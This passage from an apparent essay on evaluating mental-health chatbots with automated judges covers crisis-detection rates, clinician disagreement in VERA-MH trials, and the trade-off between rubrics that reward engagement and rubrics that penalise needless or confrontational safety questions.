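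The crisis detector in *aipsy-judge* comes closest to such a rule. It caught 92% of the messages that its target marked as a crisis, and it flagged 14% of all messages, while the target flagged 12%. In 1,000 messages, it would catch about 110 of 120 crises and raise 30 false alarms. It detects crises in the conversation, not avoidance in the reply, so a person still has to read the reply.

Referring a case to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. The three clinicians in VERA-MH's second trial disagreed on a quarter of the ratings. Their most common split was between "best practice" and the category for potentially serious harm, because the answer to a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other. Two or three people should read the most serious cases.

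### The cost of demanding engagement

A judge that rewards every attempt to address a difficult subject will also reward chatbots that pry, argue or ask everyone about suicide. The rarer real risk is, the more often asking about suicide is needless. If 2% of a chatbot's users are at risk, a chatbot that always asks would question 49 people needlessly for every person who needed it. Testing with VERA-MH's current personas would barely reveal this problem, because only 10 of the 100 are at no risk.

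Some of these mistakes are worse than others. Studies of asking people about suicide found no significant harm, so an unnecessary safety question is probably a small fault, though a chatbot that keeps repeating it will annoy people. Needless confrontation is likely to do more damage, since confrontational counselling produced more resistance in the trial with problem drinkers.

There is disagreement about how much to engage with users who have psychosis. The psychosis criteria fault a reply that challenges a delusion, asks further questions about it or encourages the user to keep talking. Yet the same paper cites clinical guidelines that recommend helping patients re-examine their beliefs and consider other explanations. The criteria may be right for chatbots, which can't examine a patient or follow up. But a general instruction to reward engagement would lead a judge to favor the replies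 that the criteria fault. With these users, it may be safe only to acknowledge their distress and refer them to professional help.

Matched replies can also show whether a repair has gone too far. A user might write, "Can we leave my mother out of it today? I'd like to prepare for the interview." One reply agrees and turns to the interview, and the other asks why the subject of the mother is so painful. Clinicians would normally prefer the first. A judge that preferred it before the repair but prefers the second afterwards has been overcorrected. Adding a blunter version of each engaged reply, with the same content, would show whether the judge has begun to reward confrontation for its own sake.

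VERA-MH's rubric penalises chatbots for asking too little about safety more heavily than for asking too much. Failing to ask when there are signs of risk puts a chatbot in the worst category, while repeated or unnecessary questions count as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm. Rubrics for hostile or resistant users need similar penalties for both mistakes, and clinicians would have to decide how much worse it is to ignore a complaint than to press a client who wanted to move on.
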